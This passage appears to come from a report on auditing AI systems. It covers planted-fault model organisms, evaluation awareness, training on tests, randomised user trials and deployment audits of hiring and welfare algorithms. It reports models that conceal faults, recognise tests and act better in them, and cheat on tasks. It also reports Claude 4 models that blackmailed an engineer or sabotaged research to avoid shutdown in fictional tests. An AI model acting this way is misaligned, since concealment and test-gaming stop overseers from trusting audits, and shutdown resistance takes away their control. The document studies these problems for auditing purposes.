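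But planting a fault can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example about when to buy a car. This training had taught them to answer only "yes" or "no", so they gave no reasons when an auditor asked. In another set of 19 models, a tool for reading internals was better at revealing the planted quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Some other training methods left conspicuous traces that made auditing easier. The detection rate for planted faults can therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate for faults that were not planted.

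Researchers have responded by trying to make the planted faults more realistic. Wang and colleagues want researchers to check that an altered model still converses and reasons like the original, and that its internal activity doesn't reveal the fault. They also blend the altered weights with the original ones, which undoes some of the damage but may weaken the fault.

Sheshadri and colleagues varied how they planted each behaviour. Across all tools, the auditing agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned it from written descriptions and had only mild training against confessing. The rate fell to 22.2% on models that had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, and on these no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles a real model that conceals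 a fault, so for now an auditor who reports finding no faults should assume the lower success rate for any fault that a model might conceal.

Taylor and colleagues went furthest, because one team built models to defeat the other. They acknowledge that this may make the faults harder to detect than accidental ones, though faults locked behind a password may be easier to remove.

The auditing agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours also found several faults in Anthropic's Claude 4 models that nobody had planted. The company then described some of these faults in its published safety report. This shows that the method can find natural faults, but its success rate is unknown because nobody can count the ones it missed.

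### Models that recognise a test

A clean result is less reassuring if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost none of this ability, known as evaluation awareness, to nearly the American level within a few months.

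These scores depend on the choice of transcripts. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, every judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, so including many of them can change the ranking. The researchers also asked the models directly, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested.

Evidence on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being in a test changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which such changes had little or no effect on a model's answers. The newest models may be more sensitive. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempts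 a model to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one task, and its author calls it tentative.

Anthropic's automated reviewers judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company doesn't say whether awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because nobody can adjust the audit's results for this awareness without that information.

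It isn't obvious whether a model will behave better or worse in a test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the stated purpose was wrong. That may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour.

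An audit is more likely to miss a fault if the model recognises tests and behaves well in them. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 100 when the model does not recognise the test. If the model recognises none of the tests, an auditor who holds 300 independent conversations has a 95% chance of seeing the fault. If it recognises 90% of them and behaves well in those, the fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, and the auditor's chance of seeing it falls to 26%. If the auditor initially put the chance of a fault at 10%, finding none should then lower it to 7.6%, but an auditor unaware that the model recognises tests would lower it to 0.5%.

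The same doubt applies to some very good published results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post from outside the company, questions this evidence, partly because the model may have recognised the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

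Auditors can reduce the problem of models recognising that they are being tested by building tests from records of real use, checking beforehand whether models recognise them, and comparing the results with operating logs. With white-box access, they can also try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it acted in a test as it did with users. When these methods are not enough, the auditor can withhold an opinion. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of an Anthropic model because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

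### Training on the test

A developer can also spoil a test by training on cases like it, even with good intentions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix a fault in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged research to reach a goal or avoid a shutdown.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%, and more of this data lowered it to about 1%. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but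 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

Other training carried over better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These conversations are very different from the test, in which the assistant faces the dilemma itself and can act on it. Training on them matched the best result on the test with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on an older version of the automated audit. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories of AIs that behave well also helped.

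Both kinds of training produced nearly the same score on the original test, so an auditor who saw only that score could not tell a broad improvement from a narrow one. Training on cases similar to those in a test makes the test detect the fault less often but leaves much of the fault in place. The auditor should therefore ask the developer which scenarios it used in training, and give most weight to tests the developer wrote after training or never saw. OpenAI revised its report on GPT-6 Astra within a week of publication to identify the tests it had built after training.

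## Testing how people fare when they use the system

In every test described so far, an auditor or software has stood in for the user. To find out whether real people do better or worse with an AI system, an auditor needs a user trial. In a randomised controlled trial, people are assigned at random to use the system or go without it. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so a difference at the end that is too large to be explained by chance must come from the system.

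### Designing the trial

Participants should resemble the people the claim is about. A ​​test of a public health assistant needs a cross-section of adults, including some who write badly or rarely use a computer. A test of a claim about misuse needs people with the skills of the attackers in question. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial for the UK AI Security Institute in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, because the institute wanted to know what AI adds for attackers below expert level. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at Amazon of whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The study set both a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge.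 For most of these weapon types, participants needed at least one college course in the relevant science but could not have finished a degree in it.

The control group represents life without the product, and the tools its members may use determine what the trial measures. The trial shows what the product adds if they may use whatever they normally would, but almost any assistant will look useful if they get no help at all. Keeping AI out of the control group has become harder since search engines began putting AI summaries above their results, so experimenters now have to block the summaries or tell participants how to avoid them.

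A developer can also give the control group a rival's model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of this kind, which compared how much the company's new model and Kimi K3 helped novices plan a biological attack. Such a comparison measures only what the new model adds to the risk from existing ones. If every developer compares its model with the latest rival, each release can appear to add little risk while the total keeps growing.

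The auditor should choose one primary outcome in advance, and it should be something people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people took part in an experiment about splitting a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind changed how they split the money. An auditor who had only asked participants what they thought of the advice would have misjudged its influence.

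Participants usually know whether they have an AI system, since there is no placebo for one, and this may affect how hard they try. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) avoided this problem by having people chat with "an advisor" without revealing whether it was GPT-5 or another participant. But it moved people to the GPT-5 group if no human partner turned up within three minutes. This accounted for 66 of the 141 people in that group, so assignment was no longer fully random. Blinding the graders is easier, and auditors have little excuse for not doing it.

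Participants' training and the length of a trial also affect what it can show. Whether participants have taken a course in using AI determines whether the trial shows what the system can do for practised users or for newcomers. Participants don't have time to learn from mistakes or form habits in a single session, which is one reason trials of AI tutors in schools run for weeks.

Participants should use the product that customers use. Many experimenters instead connect their own interface to a model through its API, the channel meant for software developers. The instructions, tools and safeguards around the same model may differ between the API and the company's app, so a trial run through the API may not predict how people would fare with the app. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) describes a check on whether this matters for health advice, in which researchers sent 50 patients' questions,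 three times each, to GPT-5.3 through the API, to ChatGPT and to ChatGPT Health.

Finally, the analyst should count each participant in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they gave up. People who find a system useless are more likely to leave, so dropping them from the analysis makes the system look better than it is.

### The Oxford medical trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels went from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

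The participants played the patient. Each was randomly assigned to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each person did up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

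The models did better alone than people did when using them. Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group was better than the AI users at naming conditions. It succeeded in somewhat under half of cases, and its odds of success were 1.76 times theirs (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). The difference would remain significant even if each person's two responses always succeeded or failed together.

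The groups did not differ significantly in choosing care, but that doesn't show the assistants were harmless. With 600 responses per group and a success rate of about 43%, the 95% margin on a difference is about ±5.6 percentage points. In a trial this small, the health assistant from the earlier example would miss its 5-point threshold even if its users did exactly as well as the control group.

The transcripts show where the information went missing:

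| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points from the model alone to the conversation, and by at least another 34 from the conversation to the user's answer. More than half of the drop therefore came after the model had suggested something correct.

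Users had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to see what went wrong earlier. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. In one pair of conversations, both users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the user told to seek emergency care had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain that a doctor would have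 asked about.

Across scenarios, the models' scores on exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, but people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time.

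Simulated patients were little better at predicting how people would fare. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, and it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of them. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right care either every time or never, whereas real people varied. The simulation also didn't show which scenarios people would find hard. When the simulated score for choosing care was ten points higher, the human score was only 2 to 3.3 points higher on average, and for naming conditions it was slightly lower. Estimates based on ten scenarios are imprecise, and the researchers added these comparisons after registering their plan, so the exact figures deserve less confidence than the main result.

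The trial has other limits. The participants weren't ill and were paid £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would. Naming the condition also matters less than getting the right care, since a patient who reaches hospital in time doesn't need to know what the disease is called.

People with medical training seem to get more out of AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with AI put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Students probably know which symptoms to mention and can spot an implausible suggestion, both of which the Oxford participants struggled to do.

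### Novices in a laboratory and at a computer

Some trials test whether AI would help users do things that endanger other people. They measure what researchers call uplift, which is how much more people can do with AI than with other public tools.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested uplift in a real laboratory. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience for eight weeks of four-hour sessions. After everyone had received four hours of training in using AI, Active Site randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled the production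 of a virus. Two couriers collected and shuffled the samples so that the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced each one.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the three core tasks, compared with 12% of the control group. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) actually completed them.

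This result leaves open whether AI made a difference, because only nine people succeeded, and one or two more successes in either group would have changed the comparison. The 95% interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. At the success rate they observed in the control group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They would have needed nearly 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with a standard two-sided test.

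Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, the true figure has a 95% chance of lying in that range and an 85.5% chance of being above 1. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these comparisons are far from independent because anyone who fails an early step also misses the later ones.

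A company could not use this trial to show that its model helps beginners in the laboratory, because the interval includes the possibility of no effect. Nor could it use the trial to show that the model gives beginners no dangerous help, because the interval also includes a large effect. A model would pass on a safety claim only if the whole interval were below the maximum uplift the criterion allows.

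Novices gained far more in a study of computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several 2025 models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The paper describes this as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On a virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts with only the internet, who had at most 30 minutes per question, scored 22.2%.

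The kind of task probably explains much of the contrast with the laboratory results. A model can write the answer to a written question, so the participant only has to recognise it and pass it on, whereas in a laboratory someone has to carry out the instructions by hand. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching a technique teaches it better than reading about it. In the computer study, AI gave no advantage on the one benchmark where every participant received the key scientific paper, which suggests that much of AI's value lay in finding information.

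The computer study was also less tightly controlled. Ten people answered the questions on six of the eight benchmarks, alternating between having AI and not having it. A few participants found some of the questions online. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Even so, the models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with AI. Models alone also did better than their users in the Oxford trial, although those users gained nothing from AI and these novices gained a lot.

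### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Nobody appears to have repeated any of these three studies with a model released in 2026, so it is unclear whether people now get more of what the models can offer. Better models could narrow the gap by asking for missing details and giving one clear recommendation, or widen it if they improve mainly on complete, well-written descriptions that ordinary users don't provide.

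Existing trials address other questions. Gupta and colleagues tested how much an Amazon model helped people write weapons plans before the model was released. They compared people who wrote plans from scratch using the model with people who had only a search engine. They also had one group write a plan without the model on the first day and revise it with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model, and the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. No group revised its plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from having more time.

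Reflection scored participants' plans on 14 indicators of whether the plans would work. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. However, doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

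A much larger trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, may already have produced part of the answer. According to its registry entry, 6,360 members of the public looked for health information with either AI or a conventional search. The trial ended in July 2025, but its results don't seem to have been published.

A company about to offer health advice to millions of people can afford to repeat the Oxford trial. The 1,298 participants received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. The doctors' time and the software cost more, but such a company can afford those too. A repeat would need new scenarios because the old ones are public.

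### Cheaper substitutes and how to validate them

Developers often release new models faster than anyone can run a trial with real people, so many evaluators have a language model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, had writing styles that were too similar and rarely showed realistic frustration. Assistants succeeded more often with them than with real people.

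The error from simulating users varies with the task and the group of users, so an auditor can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), AI assistants succeeded with real users 30.8% of the time on tasks where they never succeeded with simulated ones. On tasks where they succeeded about 60% of the time in simulation, they succeeded only 39.0% of the time with real users. The simulation therefore underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, cites a study in which simulators imitated some demographic groups and dialects less faithfully than others. An audit based on such simulators could miss a product that fails the users they imitate poorly.

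Simulations can still make a human trial more precise. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tests a method in which a model predicts participants' outcomes and researchers use the real results to correct its errors. At best, *n* participants with predictions provide as much information as *n*/(1 − *r*²) participants without them, where *r* is the correlation between predicted and real outcomes. For example, 1,000 people count as about 1,100 if the correlation is 0.3, and about 5,300 if it is 0.9. The gain is small unless the predictions are very good, but bad predictions do little harm because the estimate is still based on real people's results.

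Multi-turn tests check whether a model asks the right questions before answering. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and AI models interviewed the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in 27%, and the physicians needed fewer turns. Comparing models with professionals shows that the cases are solvable, but the simulated patient may not leave things out as a real one would.

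Auditors can also replay questions that real people have asked. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) took 171 questions that people had put to an assistant during a 14-step procedure, sent them to newer models, and compared the replies with reference answers the researchers had written with a medical professional. Replaying keeps the users' own wording and omissions, but it can't show whether a better reply would have led them to ask something different next.

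Operating logs cover far more people. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 completed sessions with Symptomate, a public symptom checker that offered both a questionnaire and a chat interface. Users chose their interface, so any difference in outcomes may come from differences between the users rather than the interfaces. The logs also record what people said they intended to do, but not what they did afterwards. A company could solve the first problem by assigning the interface at random. To solve the second, it could ask a random sample of users for permission to follow up, then check where they went for care and what a doctor found.

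People also have to interpret the conversations, and they can disagree. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters assessed conversations from the Oxford trial using an instrument designed for judging how doctors talk to patients. When a model failed to reply, one rater attributed it to a technical fault and the other called it "hostile". Before using such ratings as evidence, an auditor should have several people rate the same conversations and report how often the raters agree.

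To validate any of these substitutes, the auditor should use it to predict the results of a human trial, register the prediction, and then run the trial. The substitute should rank several products correctly and closely estimate the differences between them, for each group of users the claim covers. A simulator that works for one generation of models may fail for the next, so one success isn't enough. Until a substitute has passed this check, auditors can use it to find faults worth testing on people, but not to support a claim about how people fare.

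### Harms that develop over weeks

People's attitudes to an AI system can change as they use it. In the Active Site trial, participants with AI were less convinced in week eight than in week two that it was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped. A one-day trial would have missed both changes.

Emotional dependence also takes time to develop. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI report a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and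 problematic use.

The voice versions at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among people who used them heavily. In every version, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less.

This last finding doesn't prove that heavy use causes harm. The trial randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all makes people more dependent or lonelier than they would otherwise have been. A stronger design would assign daily time limits at random and make one group wait a few months for access. It would also need a rule for stopping early if participants were getting worse, and a follow-up after the trial to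 see whether any effect lasts.

Even a good trial with 981 people can only measure common effects. If one user in 1,000 became seriously dependent within a month, the trial would probably include one such person or none, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot was responsible.

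## Measuring what a deployed system does inside an organisation and in public

A user trial measures how people fare with a system, but many of the people a deployed system affects never use it. A job seeker whose profile doesn't come up in a recruiter's search won't know that anyone searched. The auditor depends on the organisation's records and staff for evidence about such people, and so needs outside-the-box access.

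### Following people through the process

The auditor first lists every stage between a person's entry into the process and the final outcome, and notes who or what makes the decision at each one. The auditor then finds out what the organisation records at each stage, since nobody can reconstruct a decision that was not recorded. Next, the auditor measures whether the people who enter resemble the people the service is for, what share of each group gets through each stage, and how those shares differ by type of case and by year. Once the auditor knows where the differences arise, they look for the causes.

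Measuring each stage matters because small differences multiply. Suppose a hiring process has three stages and women pass each one at 90% of men's rate. No single stage looks alarming, but women reach the end at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of men's rate. A later stage can also offset an earlier one, in which case an audit of final outcomes alone would miss the unequal treatment.

The usual measure for such comparisons is the disparate impact ratio:

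disparate impact ratio = selection rate of the group in question / selection rate of the reference group

The reference group is normally the one with the highest rate. American guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. EU and Spanish law prohibit indirect discrimination but set no such threshold. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify a cause.

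### The Barcelona hiring audit

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) followed this procedure at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with employers. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The audit covers about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

| Stage | Who or what decides | What the agency can see afterwards |
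|---|---|---|
| 1. Employer submits a vacancy | Employer | The vacancy, though no protocol exists for reviewing it |
| 2. Agency assigns an analyst | Agency | No means of comparing analysts' decisions |
| 3. Analyst chooses filters and keywords | Analyst | No record of the keywords |
| 4. TalentClue searches the profiles | Platform | Neither the matching logic nor the filters used |
| 5. TalentClue returns some profiles | Platform | Nothing about the profiles left out |
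| 6. Analyst draws up a shortlist | Analyst | The shortlist, without reasons |
| 7. Employer interviews and hires | Employer | No systematic record of what happened |

The map is useful on its own. It shows that analysts can filter candidates by sex and age at the fourth stage, though nobody knows how often they do.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates, compared with 47.6% of the city's labour force. Nobody in the data was over 55, although that age group is 15.6% of the labour force. Perhaps the agency doesn't reach older people, or employers and analysts screen them out, or somebody removed them when preparing the dataset. (The labour force is also a rough benchmark for a job agency, because most people in it already have jobs.)

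At the end of the process, women made up 49.8% of those hired, and the difference from 51.5% was not statistically significant. In terms of hiring rates, this is a disparate impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlists looked different once Galdón-Clavell broke them down:

| Comparison with men | Shortlisting rate | Men's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, jobs under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
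| Women, jobs from €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Women, jobs over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Women, part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Women, full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Non-binary candidates, all jobs | 3.51% | 11.89% | 0.295 |

The overall parity in hires is compatible with the disparities in shortlists if employers hired shortlisted women more readily than shortlisted men. But the agency doesn't systematically collect outcomes after the shortlist, so the parity figure comes from the stage with the poorest records. The figure must also rest on fewer than about 3,300 independent hires, because a gap of 1.7 percentage points would have been statistically significant in a larger sample.

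Galdón-Clavell says the contrast shows what a model-only audit would miss, and argues that the system would have passed an audit of the kind New York's hiring law requires. I think the case supports a narrower conclusion, because counting hires does not test the model and nobody tested TalentClue's matching separately. It shows that one total can hide large differences between stages and types of job, which is reason enough to break results down.

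### Testing the Barcelona findings

The dataset doesn't include candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, so the auditor couldn't compare women with equally qualified men. Galdón-Clavell argues that the gap in full-time jobs can't reflect candidates' preferences because analysts do the matching. But analysts work from profiles, which may well say what hours a person wants, and one of the paper's charts refers to the role "applied to". It is safer to conclude, as the paper does elsewhere, that the data cannot separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts.

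The ratio of 0.786 is clearly below 1, but the dataset is too small to show with confidence that it is below 0.80. At these shortlisting rates, distinguishing 0.786 from 0.80 with 95% confidence would take about 280,000 independent entries for each sex, more than the whole dataset holds. The real uncertainty is even larger because the same candidate can appear in many entries. An auditor should report a substantial gap between the sexes, but should not report that the ratio fails the 0.80 threshold.

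The 3.51% figure for non-binary candidates represents ten of 285 entries. If the entries were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.16 to 0.53, so the disparity would be large even at the upper end. But the entries could come from a few dozen people, and a few unsuccessful repeat applicants could account for much of the difference. Galdón-Clavell rightly calls the result indicative.

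Breaking results down also makes false alarms more likely. The audit compares 20 sectors as well as salary bands, contract types, ages, levels of education and places of origin. The main results have *p*-values below 0.001, so they would remain significant after a correction for 50 comparisons, again assuming the entries are independent.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. If 24% of records lack gender, about 378,000 include it, but the paper reports more than 240,000 each for men and women. Men's overall shortlisting rate, 11.89%, is higher than their rate in any salary band, so the bands must leave out many entries. The paper also reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of the 242 people in the non-EU group to employers, which is less than one person. These inconsistencies don't eliminate the main disparities, but readers can't recompute the disparities without the underlying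 counts.

The author also works for Eticas, an audit firm, and recommends continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluation providers, a service such firms could sell. This possible commercial interest is a reason to want the counts published, but not to dismiss the findings, since an EU research project funded the work and the agency cooperated with it.

Repeated measurement is still worthwhile, because an audit in only 2017 or only 2022 would have missed how the agency's shortlisting changed. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%, as competition for places probably grew. Halving both sexes' rates would have cut the gap only to about 3.3 points, so women's relative position improved as well.

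An auditor could trace the cause by borrowing the method of the résumé experiments. The auditor would test the platform by entering matched profiles that differ only in sex, then test the analysts by giving several of them the same returned profiles, with names and sex hidden for half of them. Neither test is expensive, and logging every search from now on would cost even less.

### A fairness-adjusted model in live use

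Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

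The model scored each application on 15 features, which excluded gender and nationality, and flagged any score above 0.56. The city then had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
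| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Three of the measures show the model treating non-Dutch applicants worse, while the false discovery rate shows the reverse. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure is also more practical because it requires outcomes only for the people flagged, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the others had done nothing wrong.

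The measures conflict for an arithmetical reason. If *p* is the share of a group's applications that merit investigation, then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × *t*

where FDR is the false discovery rate and *t* is the share of those applications that the model flags. The table implies that *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. With different values of *p*, an imperfect model that has the same FDR and the same *t* for both groups must have different false positive rates. Lighthouse Reports says that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another, which goes too far. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, though it can't close all of them unless it makes no mistakes.

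The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The data scientists then reweighted the training cases, which almost eliminated the gap. Among applications that merited investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals, and they did the opposite among the rest. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

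The live pilot followed in 2023, with nearly 1,600 applications. The adjusted model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It flagged more people than caseworkers did and was hardly better at finding applications that merited investigation. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last edited in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally and judging applications better than staff.

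More than half of the training cases merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population, so the threshold was probably too low. That would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal in who was wrongly flagged. Chance may have contributed to the reversal. If there had been 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women (a rate 22% higher), the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.3 to 6.9 percentage points. Lighthouse Reports gives no interval for the real figure.

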